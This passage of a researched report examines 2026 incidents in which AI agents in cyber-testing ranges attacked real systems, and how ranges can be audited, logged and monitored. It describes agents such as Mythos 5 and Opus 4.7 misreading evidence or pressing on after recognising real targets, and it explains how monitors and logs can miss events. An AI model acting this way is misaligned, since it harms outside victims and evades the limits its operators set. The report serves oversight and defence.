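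The assumption of independence is a bigger problem, because four of the six breaches came from the scenario with the real company's name. The 35% is an average that might not describe either that scenario or the others. If Anthropic ran that scenario 1,000 times (its post doesn't give the number), the breach rate there was 1 in 250, and another 10,000 runs would almost certainly cause more breaches. The rate across all the other scenarios would then be about 1 in 70,000, and 10,000 more runs of those would have only a 13% chance of causing a breach.

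If the four runs count as one event because they had the same cause, there were three events in total, and the chance of at least one event in 10,000 runs falls to 19%. AISI's runs weren't independent either, since later agents reused what an earlier one had left behind. An operator would probably learn more about its own risk by checking each scenario for mistakes than by applying an average from someone else's tests.

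### What did the agents believe?

The agents ranged from ones that stopped when they realised a target was real to ones that knew it was real and carried on. This account of what they believed relies mainly on the reasoning they wrote during the runs, which may not show everything that influenced their actions.

Heather Adkins, Google's vice-president of security engineering, said that Gemini thought the websites were part of its test and stopped in all three cases. Anthropic's internal research model also assumed at first that its targets were simulated. When it found that the machine it had broken into belonged to a cloud account unrelated to the task, it concluded that the target was real and stopped.

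Early in the run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package would be a real attack, and "NOT okay", if this were the real internet. But it wrongly concluded that the environment was staged. It didn't recognise the certificate authorities (the organisations that vouch for a website's identity), although they were genuine, and it took the machines' 2026 date as proof of staging. When outside machines began to install the package, it treated them as part of the staging too.

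To publish the package, Mythos 5 needed an account, which required an email address. It looked for a phone number to register an email address with, and tried several ways to get money for the number before finding an email provider that didn't require one. Anthropic says a human participant would probably have realised by then that this was no longer just a test.

In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real but didn't stop. In two of them, it decided that the company must be part of the exercise.

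The agents that attacked Hugging Face had less excuse, because some of them wrote that they were attacking an outside company. One called this "arguably unauthorized" but still wanted the solution. Another hesitated until a third agent posted "GO" on the message board, and took that as authorisation. Others refused to take part, and a few took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. The evidence on what the agents in AISI's test believed is mixed.

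In July, Anthropic said that its models had "arguably reasonably" taken real systems for simulated ones, and that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. By September, it had identified two recurring problems in the models themselves, according to CNA. One was biased reasoning, in which Claude dismissed or misread evidence that it was on the live internet. The other was recklessness, a willingness to take potentially harmful actions to complete a task. The September account seems to fit the evidence better, at least for Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7.

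Anthropic's July account is weak evidence that newer models behave better, although the oldest of its three models carried on and the newest stopped. Anthropic warns against reading much into three uncontrolled cases, and OpenAI's research model, which was also new, did far more damage than Opus 4.7.

Clearer instructions might have helped. Anthropic thinks Claude probably wouldn't have gone onto the internet if the prompt had explained which systems were in scope. However, some agents went elsewhere even though AISI had named the networks in scope and Irregular had given the models the internal addresses where they would find the target.

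### A setup error or a problem with the models?

Irregular argues that its incident shows nothing particularly notable about the capabilities or behaviour of any specific model. The real domain lacked several common protections, so it was easy for most frontier models to break into.

The website's poor security matters when judging the agents' capability, because they got in mostly by using weak passwords and well-known techniques. But it doesn't explain why Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising that the company was real.

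The US agencies' guidance of October 2026 also recognises that setup errors and model behaviour can both contribute to an incident. It defines a control incident as significant uninstructed actions by an agent that compromise the limits set by its operator. The agencies' examples include an agent exploiting a weakness introduced by human error, according to The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*.

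Irregular also said that the developers' disclosures all concerned the same underlying issue, from a single scenario, and so were "not materially separate incidents". Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that incidents can share a root cause and still be separate. Anthropic reported that each of its three incidents involved a different scenario, which supports his objection.

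Woodward also found three explanations in Irregular's post for the matching name: human error, a domain too obscure to notice, and the possibility that someone registers a matching domain after the test is built. He argues that Irregular's plan to keep rechecking names would directly address only the last of these. That seems a little harsh, because a second check might also catch a name that the first one missed. His broader complaint is harder to answer, because the post gives no total number of incidents and no criteria outsiders could use to verify the improvements.

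Other critics were blunter. Zack Korman, who runs the security company Embroidery, called the post "full of excuses". Justin Elze of the consultancy TrustedSec thought Irregular should have solved its monitoring problems before selling tests. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told Semafor that keeping models off the internet was a matter of "basic control measures".

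Some of the criticism is wrong. Irregular says that manual review is insufficient but still necessary, so its promise of more review is consistent, although The Record suggests it is a contradiction. Irregular also states in its published text that the affected parties have been notified, whereas The Record reports that the post doesn't say whether the victims were told.

### What would have prevented each failure?

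The accidental internet connection was the easiest fault to prevent, and without it the matching name would have done no harm. Anthropic says that checking all the internet connections in advance would have helped to reveal the problem sooner. The operator of the haulage range could test for such a connection before each run by making the attacker's machine try to reach a few outside addresses that the operator owns, and cancel the run if any of them responds.

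The same check wouldn't have helped AISI, because the connection was working as planned. AISI needed technical limits on what agents could do online and monitoring that could interrupt them. It also needed to reconsider its judgement, made with earlier models, that open access was an acceptable risk. AISI admits that it didn't do this quickly enough as models improved.

Frontier could probably have avoided its failure by keeping local copies of the software packages and leaving GitHub off the allowlist.

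Better configuration probably wouldn't have been enough at OpenAI, which had tested and validated its sandbox before the agents found flaws that nobody knew about. An operator can't check for such flaws in advance, but more layers of isolation can limit the damage. The operator can also act on early warnings, which OpenAI didn't do in May.

It can also give agents less reason to break out. OpenAI is training its models to report impossible tasks or stop safely instead of trying increasingly questionable methods. In later tests on ExploitGym, using the control program and instructions of the public ChatGPT product reduced the models' tendency to attack infrastructure, in the best case by a factor of more than 100. However, capability tests often run without such protections.

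When prevention fails, the damage depends on how quickly someone stops the run. Mythos 5's package ran on 15 systems in about an hour, so even the 30 minutes OpenAI now allows for checking a severe alert could be too long.

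## How can a range be audited?

In a range audit, someone other than the operator checks that the range was configured, isolated, monitored and recorded as claimed. Such a check could have found the accidental internet connection in Irregular's tests before any model used it. Zhuo and colleagues would allow offensive agents only on audited ranges, but they don't specify what the audit should cover. The Vanguard USA reports that NIST, NSA and CISA also recommend that independent external auditors assess an operator's controls, monitoring and incident detection.

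### Before, during and after a test

The US Defense Department divides its cyber tests into stages. CSIAC (2025), one of the department's information centres, lists a readiness review, the test itself, an evaluation, and a report that includes evidence management. An audit of the haulage range could follow the same order.

Before the run, the auditor compares the range with its documents. If the documents list 26 machines and a firewall that blocks all outside traffic, the auditor counts the running machines and reads the firewall's active rules. The auditor then runs the outside connection test from every machine, not only the attacker's, because an agent that takes over the mail server can use any connection the mail server has. If the documents allow one connection, the auditor checks that it works and that others fail. Shortly before each run, the auditor should confirm that no real domain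 matches a fictional target's name.

The auditor should also test the monitors. One way is to plant harmless violations, such as a login with a canary password, and count how many the monitors catch. Even if they catch 30 out of 30, the true detection rate could still be about 90%. Planted violations are also probably easier to spot than the ones an agent invents, so the monitors could catch a smaller share of those. To test the shutdown, the auditor can switch off the logging and see whether the virtual machines pause.

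During the run, the auditor needs at least two records from different machines. On the haulage range, the control program records each command and the gateway records each connection. If the gateway's record includes a connection that no recorded command explains, the command record may be incomplete, or the agent may have started a program that acts by itself. The Mitiga executive who counted the year's incidents for TechRadar recommends treating the agent's account of itself as a claim rather than evidence.

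After the run, the auditor compares the records and looks for near-misses as well as incidents. The US agencies define a near-miss as an event that presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without becoming one, according to The National Law Review. If an agent found an open route out of the haulage range but ran out of budget before using it, that would probably count. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion piece, proposes a common format for reporting such events that covers the agent's assignment, the boundary it crossed, the evidence, how the operator contained it, and the effects. An auditor could use these reports to spot a weakness that several operators share.

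### How a log can reveal tampering

An auditor who arrives after the test depends on the operator's log, and the operator may want to hide an embarrassing entry. A tamper-evident log makes such changes visible by using hashes. A hash is a short code that a fixed function calculates from some data. In the log, each entry's hash depends on the entry itself and on the previous hash:

*hₙ* = *H*(*hₙ₋₁*, *mₙ*)

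Here *mₙ* is the content of entry *n*, *hₙ* is its hash and *H* is the function.

For example, suppose the log of the haulage range records only which machine the agent contacted. The machines are numbered 1 to 26, and 99 stands for an outside address. A toy hash function adds the previous hash to the machine number, multiplies the sum by 37 and keeps the last three digits. The first entry records machine 1 and uses 0 as the previous hash, so its hash is 037. The second entry records an outside address. Adding 37 and 99 gives 136, and 136 times 37 is 5,032, so its hash is 032.

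| Entry | Machine contacted | Original hash | Correct hash after someone changes entry 2 to machine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (public website) | 037 | 037 |
| 2 | 99 (outside address) | 032 | 443 |
| 3 | 2 (mail server) | 258 | 465 |
| 4 | 14 (staff computer) | 064 | 723 |

If the operator changes entry 2 to hide the outside connection, an auditor who recalculates its hash will get 443, but the log will still have 032. If the operator also replaces that hash with 443, the hash of entry 3 will be wrong, because it was calculated from 032. The operator would have to replace every later hash as well.

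The toy function has only 1,000 possible hashes, so someone could easily find a false entry with the same hash as the real one. Real logs use functions such as SHA-256, which has 2²⁵⁶ possible hashes. Nobody knows a practical way to find a second entry with the same SHA-256 hash.

An operator who holds the only copy of the log can still cheat by rebuilding the whole chain. The false log would be internally consistent but end in 723. To prevent this, the operator can regularly give the latest hash to someone else, such as the auditor or the client. If the auditor already holds 064, the false log won't match. The hash doesn't reveal the agent's attack methods, so it is safe to share.

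If the operator deposits a hash of the log with an outside party every hour, it still has up to an hour to rewrite the newest entries. The hash also has to be taken out of a sealed range. OpenAI's agents found flaws in almost all the services the company had kept for purposes such as logging, so it might be safer for a member of staff to copy the hash out by hand.

A tamper-evident log can't show what the range never recorded. If the logging program stops for ten minutes, or the agent finds a route around the gateway, the remaining entries still form a valid chain. The program can write an entry every few seconds, so that a gap shows when it stopped. A connection that bypassed the gateway would leave no gap, and the auditor could find it only in another machine's records. The chain also can't show whether an entry was true when the range wrote it.

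### Tracing old runs to a faulty configuration

Operators often discover faults months after a test. Anthropic took about seven months to find out what an early version of Opus 4.6 had done in January. According to the Mitiga executive, a false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days, and OpenAI notified Australia of a breach 84 days after it happened. An operator who deleted logs after 90 days would have lost the evidence in the Opus case and barely kept it in the other two.

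An investigator needs the original records of a test because running it again may not produce the same result. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* describes a NIST workshop in May 2026 where participants noted that AI systems can produce different outputs under similar conditions, which makes incidents hard to reproduce. The US agencies also recommend preserving the model's weights and the test environment as far as the investigation requires.

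A commentary in SC Media, a security trade publication, proposes that evaluators keep a dated record of every run. The record would list the version of the test environment, the network rules in force, the targets, the model and its safeguards, whether clients shared the infrastructure, and where to find the evidence.

Suppose the haulage range has completed 12,000 runs when an engineer discovers that firewall configuration 7 let the mail server reach the internet. If the records show that 1,900 runs used configuration 7, the operator can search those first and tell the clients concerned. Without the records, the operator would have to reconstruct which runs used it. Recording a hash of the settings would be safer than relying on the configuration's name alone, because someone might change a firewall rule without renaming the configuration, but any change to the settings would give a different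 hash.

The commentary also proposes two contract terms. One requires the evaluator to notify a client of any serious defect in infrastructure that the client's runs used, even if the defect was found during another client's test. The other lets the client ask the evaluator to check the client's past runs against the faulty configuration.

Ordinary contracts often require a provider to notify a client only when something goes wrong in that client's own test. The broader terms would have given every client who used Irregular's faulty scenario the right to be told of the fault once Irregular knew. Irregular wants a clearer process for documenting each test's setup and an agreed way to share transcripts after an incident.

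These terms cost little and don't need a new institution, but they help only the client. The real haulier in the earlier example, whose website an agent attacks by mistake, has no contract with the operator. The terms also give the operator a reason not to look for defects, since finding one would mean telling every affected client. An outside auditor would help by looking for defects independently.

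### Why most alarms are false

Monitors on a range raise many false alarms because permitted attacks look like forbidden ones. Irregular's scenario with the matching name tested whether a model could help a malicious employee steal data and avoid detection, so the model could hide its tracks without having left the range.

Real incidents are rare, which makes this worse. The table shows roughly what would happen in 100,000 runs if one run in 10,000 went out of bounds, and a detector caught 90% of those but wrongly flagged 1% of normal runs.

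| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-bounds runs | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Normal runs | 1,000 | 98,990 | 99,990 |

Only 9 of the 1,009 alarms (0.9%) would be real. If checking an alarm took half an hour, the staff would spend about 500 hours finding nine incidents. After a hundred false alarms in a row, they might start dismissing alarms without checking them properly.

Catching every bad run would barely raise the share of alarms that are real, because only 10 of 1,010 would be. Reducing false alarms helps much more. For half the alarms to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about one normal run in 11,000.

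The figures get worse if the detector judges each action separately. If a normal run has 300 actions and each has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, about 95% of normal runs will set off at least one.

An auditor should ask for the false-alarm rate on the range's own normal runs. A vendor's figure from an office network would be misleading, because attacks are rare there but routine on a range. Alarms based on where an agent acts should have a far lower false-alarm rate, but a range with any live access still needs a monitor that judges behaviour.

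### Assurance levels for AI companies

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit of an AI company can justify. They stress that their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Duration | Main evidence | What it could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Tests through the model's normal interface; company statements | Gaps between documents and practice; deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
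| AAL-2 | Months | Samples of logs, internal records, interviews, repeated tests | Problems outside the samples; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Years | Full access and continuous monitoring | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitors | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

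By January 2026, auditors had tried AAL-1 in early pilots. Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026, and thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might follow in 2027 with enough investment. Many of them work for organisations that evaluate or audit AI systems and could gain business from the proposal.

The levels apply to whole companies, so they don't fit a range exactly. An AAL-1 auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value. If Irregular's clients had relied on that approach, they would have accepted a sincere but mistaken statement that the range was offline. Testing the connection directly would have taken much less work than such an audit and would have found the fault.

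AAL-2 relies on sampling, which works badly for rare events. A random sample of 1,000 of Anthropic's 141,006 runs would have had about a 4% chance of including any of the six breaches. Sampling works better for faults that affect many runs, such as a wrong firewall rule.

Brundage and colleagues include tamper-evident logging only at AAL-4, but they mean logs across a company's entire infrastructure, with formally verified software. A chain of hashes for a single range's logs is much easier to build, and an operator could add one now.

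Of their ideas, live certification may be the most useful for ranges. A live certificate lapses or drops to a lower level when the conditions behind it change. Tests before a model's release are too rushed for a months-long audit each time, so an auditor could instead approve one configuration of the haulage range in advance. Before each run, software would compare the current settings with the approved ones and suspend the certificate if they didn't match.

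### Secure access and laboratory accreditation

In May 2026 the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, published *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), which covers how to give outside evaluators access to AI models. The framework is based mainly on three workshops and consultations, which involved 39 experts in all. It distinguishes three levels of access, from sending questions to a model (AL1) to inspecting its weights and training data (AL3). It also includes a matrix that rates how much each type of access contributes to risks such as theft of the model, stolen credentials, or access that continues after the evaluation ends.

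The framework protects the developer's model from people who gain access through an evaluation. It doesn't cover whether the model could escape from the evaluator's range, so an evaluator could follow all of it and still connect the range to the internet by mistake. Google supported the project, and participants included AI developers, which may help explain the focus on protecting developers' property.

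Some of its controls would still be useful in a range audit. Credentials would expire automatically, evaluators would log and review sessions, and contracts would require notification of incidents. Hurel and colleagues also suggest assessing an evaluator's security before granting access. That assessment would be a natural time to require an audit of the range.

Accreditation is the most established of the models. ISO/IEC 17025 is the international standard for laboratories that test, for example, drinking water or electrical equipment. A national accreditation body checks that a laboratory has suitable staff, equipment and methods for particular tests. The laboratory must keep records detailed enough to repeat a test, if possible under nearly the same conditions. When it discovers faulty work, it must consider the effect on earlier results and notify customers where necessary. These requirements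 cover much of what the SC Media commentary proposes for contracts.

Accredited laboratories also have to compare their results with those of other laboratories where possible. An accreditation body could compare range operators in a similar way, by giving each one a copy of the haulage range with several hidden faults, such as an open route from the mail server, and counting how many each operator finds.

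Accreditation shows that a laboratory is competent at a defined method, but there is no agreed method yet for showing that a range can contain a strong agent. Assessors also visit only periodically, while ranges and models change constantly, so accreditation would work best alongside automatic checks before each run.

| Model | Main purpose | What it would add to a range audit | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
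| AI Assurance Levels | Confidence in an AI company's safety claims | Clear limits on what an audit can show; live certification | No specific criteria for ranges |
| RUSI's framework | Protecting a model during outside evaluation | Controls on evaluators' access and credentials | Doesn't check the range's isolation |
| Traceability clauses | Finding affected runs later | Run records, notification, checks of past runs | Prevents nothing by itself; no rights for outsiders |
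| Laboratory accreditation | Competence at defined tests | Outside assessors, repeatable records, comparison tests | No agreed method for testing containment |

### Who could audit the auditors?

If Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had each audited only their own runs at Irregular, none would have seen that the others had the same problem. A single auditor for the whole range could have seen it, but would also have had great influence over the safety claims of four competitors.

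Brundage and colleagues say that an auditor's pay must not depend on its findings, and that an auditor should avoid relying heavily on one client. Other industries often treat getting 10% or 15% of annual fees from one client as a threat to independence. An auditor with four equal clients would get 25% of its income from each, and would need ten to get down to 10%. Brundage and colleagues concede that there may be too few frontier companies for auditors to meet these limits, though an auditor could also take on other kinds of work.

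Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that AI companies pay into a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum would help set up. An auditor would then have less to fear from displeasing any one company. However, the Forum is an industry body, so the companies could still jointly influence the auditor unless someone else appointed it.

Sharing an auditor also creates a risk that one company's secrets reach another. Using a separate team for each client would reduce that risk, but the teams might miss a fault that several clients share. For ranges, a reasonable compromise is for the auditor to compare configurations across clients without showing anyone another company's transcripts.

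Brundage and colleagues want a separate body to inspect the auditors. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created to oversee financial auditors after scandals such as Enron. The new body would set standards for AI audits, accredit auditors and withdraw accreditation from bad ones. It could also have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access and compare the conclusions. A significant share of its board would come from outside the AI and auditing industries, and several governments could appoint members.

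Repeating audits seems especially useful in a small market, because it can expose a careless auditor even if clients have few alternatives. Repeating a range audit that depends on a brief test would be harder, since the range may have changed before the second auditor tests it. The operator would have to preserve the range's configuration between audits.

A government institute could do some of this work, but AISI runs its own ranges and had a failure in July, so it would need an outside auditor too. Secrecy is another obstacle in the United States. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* reports that the government doesn't plan to publish its framework for assessing the cyber risks of frontier models. There are good reasons to keep attack tasks secret, but the criteria for isolation and logging could be public. If they aren't, outsiders can't tell how strict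 a standard an approved range met.

### Is there a recognised standard yet?

There doesn't seem to be a recognised standard for auditing ranges that hold AI agents. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues found no universally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria even for auditing frontier AI systems in general. They cite AEF-1, an early standard for AI evaluations, which covers areas such as conflicts of interest, the evaluator's access and limits on publication. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document from an international network of government AI institutes, leaves sandbox configuration to other publications, including ones by NIST and METR.

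The October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA is the closest substitute. An auditor could turn much of it into a checklist, but it is voluntary and isn't a scheme for certifying ranges. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST also plans to update its main incident-response guide and may extend its log-management guide to cover forensic evidence from AI systems.

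In August, Irregular promised a white paper on how to run cyber evaluations securely, including standards for internet access. The paper apparently had not appeared by early December 2026. For now, a client that wants an audited range has to agree on the criteria with the operator.

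## Do attacks in a range give defenders anything they can use?

An audit can show that a range contains an offensive agent, but not that running the agent there was worth the risk. Zhuo and colleagues see improving defence as the purpose of a range. A range can produce four kinds of useful output.

| Output | Example from the haulage range | What the range needs |
|---|---|---|
| A measure of the threat | An agent reaches the customer database in 4 of 10 runs | A realistic network, even if its designers planted the flaws |
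| Unknown flaws in real software | An agent finds a flaw in the mail program that its makers don't know about | Unmodified copies of software that other people use |
| Records for detection and training | Logs of 500 attacks show what intruders do after stealing a password | Complete logs, with normal activity for comparison |
| A test of one organisation's defences | The firm's monitoring raises no alarm when an agent copies the database | A close copy of that firm's machines, settings and monitoring |

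A range that helps measure the threat from AI agents may be useless for finding flaws that defenders can fix. For AgentCyberRange, Liu and colleagues planted a flaw in WordPress, a program for running websites, by removing code that restricts which files it will read. An agent that finds this flaw has shown some skill, which helps measure the threat. But ordinary WordPress sites still have that code, so defenders have nothing to report or patch. A range whose only flaws are planted can't reveal a new flaw in anyone's software.

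### Where the new flaws come from

Liu and colleagues' agents found valid flaws outside the scoring list. Some were already public, and the team confirmed the new ones by hand. GPT-5.5 found the ComfyUI flaw, which could let an attacker tamper with the program's files and perhaps take control of it. ComfyUI has more than 115,000 stars on GitHub, a rough sign of popularity, so the finding could matter to many people.

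However, the agents found these flaws in single web applications, each in its own container, not on the eight ranges with many machines. One of those ranges required exploiting a newly discovered flaw in an application whose source code the agent could read only with a password from the company wiki, but no agent got that far.

Projects that didn't use a range have found far more. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge asked teams to build systems that find and repair flaws without human help. According to *SoK* (2026), a research analysis of the contest, the targets were real open-source projects written in C and Java. The systems worked on source code and didn't have to break into a network.

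Seven teams reached the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, held in August 2025. The organisers had planted 63 flaws, of which the teams' systems found 54 and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). The systems also found 18 real flaws that the organisers had not planted, and produced patches for 11 of them. Patches took 45 minutes on average. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that all 11 patches for real flaws were for Java programs and that the teams patched none of the six real flaws in C.

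DARPA gives a cost of about $152 per task, but a successful task could be a repaired flaw, a proof that a flaw exists, or an assessment of a bug report. The teams spent about $359,000 in total, or roughly $6,600 for each of the 54 flaws they patched (43 planted and 11 real). That overstates the cost of using a single system, because seven systems were searching the same code.

The finalists then turned to software in everyday use. Cybersecurity Dive reports that by March 2026 they had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and the database program SQLite.

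Project Glasswing, which Anthropic started in April 2026, gave about 50 partner organisations restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that after a month the partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity in their software. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing the model. Earlier in the year, Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 Firefox flaws in two weeks, according to *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to scan over 1,000 open-source projects. This work, too, mostly involved searching code rather than attacking a range.

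Searching code finds more flaws, probably because an agent with the source code can start looking for them immediately, while an agent on a range uses much of its budget getting from one machine to the next. A defender who only wants to find new flaws probably doesn't need a range.

A range can instead show what an attacker could reach by exploiting a flaw, which is useful because there are far more flaws than any defender can treat as urgent. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports about 95,000 CVEs (numbered public records of flaws) for the year by mid-November. Only about 200 of them were on the US government's list of flaws that attackers have exploited. The list leaves out attacks that nobody noticed, but even if it missed nine in ten exploited flaws, only about 2% of the year's flaws would have been exploited. An attack on a copy of the haulage firm's network could show which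 few matter to that firm.

### From an attack record to an installed patch

Suppose an agent on the haulage range takes over the mail server, which runs an unmodified copy of a real mail program. The operator has a record of the agent's several hundred commands and suspects that one of them exploited an unknown flaw.

To confirm a finding, an engineer cuts the record down to the shortest input that causes the fault, then tries it on a fresh copy of the program's latest version. The fault may not recur there, because it depends on a setting that exists only on the range or because the program's maintainers have already fixed it. The engineer also has to judge how serious the fault is, which AI models often overestimate. Of 1,752 findings in open-source software that Mythos Preview rated high or critical, human reviewers confirmed 1,587 as real flaws but only 1,094 as high or critical.

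**Patch.** If the mail program is open source, the engineer or an agent can write a patch. If it is a commercial product, the operator may not have the source code, and only the manufacturer can repair it. Even a patch written with the source code can easily block only the input in the attack record and leave the underlying mistake in place, so that a slightly different input still works.

A **regression test** sends the original input to the repaired program and checks that the attack now fails. It also has to check that ordinary mail still arrives, because a server that rejects every message would block the attack too. Some users no longer want to wait for testing. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reports that Canonical, the company behind the Ubuntu operating system, lets paying customers install patches written by AI agents before its engineers have finished testing them.

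**Disclosure.** The operator sends the maintainers a private report with the patch and the test. By convention, the finder waits 90 days before publishing the details, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. In the meantime, the operator can publish a hash of the report, as Anthropic does for its own findings, so that anyone can later check that the operator had the finding when it published the hash. The maintainers may reject the report or not have time to read it.

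**Installation.** A patch protects only the systems on which it is installed. In autumn 2026, a researcher at Anthropic reported a flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, that could let an attacker take over some servers remotely without a password. The fix changed four lines of code. An earlier edition of Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) says the kernel's developers released it in mid-October, but on 31 October Ubuntu and Red Hat, which package Linux for many companies, still listed their versions as vulnerable. It also reports that a security researcher had found about 2.1 million servers that might be exposed, and saw signs that others were already searching for them.

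In 2025, an official at the US health research agency ARPA-H said that healthcare organisations take 491 days on average to patch a flaw, compared with 60 to 90 days in other sectors, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON*. At that pace, writing a patch in 45 minutes instead of a week hardly shortens the time a hospital stays vulnerable.

### Can maintainers absorb the reports?

Anthropic's open-source scans provide the best public figures on how many findings reach each stage. Its disclosure dashboard (Anthropic, 2026) gives these totals for 2 November.

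| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

The stages don't form a simple sequence, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports straight to maintainers without the firms' review. Only about 12% of the reported flaws had a patch. In May, the share was 14% for flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic attributed this partly to how recent the reports were, but also admitted that the low number reflected a real problem and that some maintainers had asked it to slow down. New reports have kept arriving since then, which holds the share down.

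VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is more critical. VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, counts only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger and compares them with all 37,966 possible flaws. The comparison seems unfair, because maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has reported to them. The count also looks too low, since VulnCheck has traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic.

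VulnCheck's figures on duplicates are harder to dismiss. The ledger listed two duplicates in September and more than 1,600 by November. VulnCheck argues that the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to find and fix the flaw first. Anthropic counts duplicates as true positives, along with flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix. Its 94.2% true-positive rate therefore measures how often reviewed findings were real, but not how often the reports were useful to maintainers.

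In October, Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, an opt-in service that leaves more of the checking to the maintainers. According to VulnCheck, the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of the 34 published reports they received from the service. They accepted six as low-severity flaws and hadn't decided on the other nine. One project isn't a fair sample, but reading 25 reports to find six minor flaws is a poor use of a volunteer's time.

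A range operator can save a software maintainer a lot of time by sending a good patch and regression test with each report. As an invented example, suppose a volunteer has ten hours a week for security, and needs two hours to judge a report and eight more to repair a real flaw. If the patch and test cut the repair to three hours, the volunteer can deal with two real flaws a week instead of one.

| What the volunteer receives | Average time per report | Flaws fixed per week |
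|---|---|---|
| Half the reports are valid, no patches | 6 hours | 0.8 |
| All the reports are valid, no patches | 10 hours | 1.0 |
| Half the reports are valid, good patches | 3.5 hours | 1.4 |
| All the reports are valid, good patches | 5 hours | 2.0 |

Here, attaching patches helps more than removing false reports, and the two together more than double the number of repairs. This supports Zhuo and colleagues' plan to turn attack records into patches and tests, as long as the patches are good. A bad patch would take the volunteer longer to review than to ignore. Even in the best case, the volunteer can keep up with at most two reports a week.

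Money can increase that capacity. Companies that repair their own code are much faster than volunteers. In the three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, a tool for scanning code, customers used it to patch over 2,100 flaws. Red Hat's Lightwell project has fixed more than 400 previously unknown flaws in Java libraries since June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Red Hat’s Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities*. The project is backed by 20,000 engineers and $5 billion. The Red Hat executive in charge says the real work is adapting each fix to the older versions that customers still run.

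Faster repairs also mean more patches to install. Microsoft fixed nearly 1,100 flaws in its November release, compared with an average of about 100 a month in 2025. A small haulage firm with one part-time administrator can't test that many changes. It will either install them all untested and risk breaking something, or fall behind on patching.

### What can a defender learn from attack records?

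The simplest use of an attack record is to write a detection rule, which tells a monitoring system what to look for. Liu and colleagues' agents relied mainly on ordinary tools, curl and the programming language Python, so a rule for detecting specialised hacking software would miss much of what they did. Rules that match one particular attack file would soon stop working, because the agents could alter the file.

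Rules based on behaviour should hold up better. On the haulage range, for example, an agent on a staff computer might contact all the other machines within a minute, and a rule could flag any machine that does this. But on the firm's real network, the backup server might do the same every night. A range with simulated users reproduces only the habits its designers thought of, so the firm would have to test the rule on its own logs before relying on it.

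Training a defensive agent is harder than writing a rule, partly because defence is harder to score. An agent rewarded only for keeping the attacker out may learn to disconnect everything. Some defenders in the Dynamic Cyber Ranges experiments did much the same without such training.

Researchers have trained defenders in simulated networks for years. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues describe work in which defenders trained alongside attackers in CyberBattleSim, a network simulator, and became better at withstanding sophisticated attackers. But agents of this type choose from a fixed list of abstract actions, such as "isolate machine 4", in simulations with tens of machines at most. The researchers say this approach doesn't transfer to working networks, where isolating a machine takes a series of real commands, each of which can go wrong. They were arguing for their own approach, which uses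 language models on emulated networks, but the objection seems sound.

More attack records don't necessarily produce a better defender. Researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH retrained AI agents on a larger set of prompt injections, which are hidden instructions that try to take control of an agent. In three of four tests, the agents became easier to hijack, according to Help Net Security. The attacks were apparently repetitive, judging by the article's headline. Ranges could easily have the same problem, because a thousand runs on one network may produce nearly identical attack records.

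None of these experiments tests the full sequence that Zhuo and colleagues propose, in which language-model agents attack a range, records of the attacks train a separate defender, and the defender protects a live network. The closest evidence on the last step comes from DARPA's finalists, although they worked on source code. Their skills transferred beyond the contest, but only after a lot of engineering. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the finalists had to rework their systems to handle real flaws instead of planted ones, accept a wider variety of inputs, and write reports that people could read. Trail of Bits, which came second, built a new system to analyse the software inside medical devices.

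### Testing one organisation's defences

If the aim is to test the haulage firm's own defences, repairs can be much faster. Suppose the agent gets into the database with a password that an administrator also used on the office wiki. The firm can change the password the same day, without waiting for an outside maintainer.

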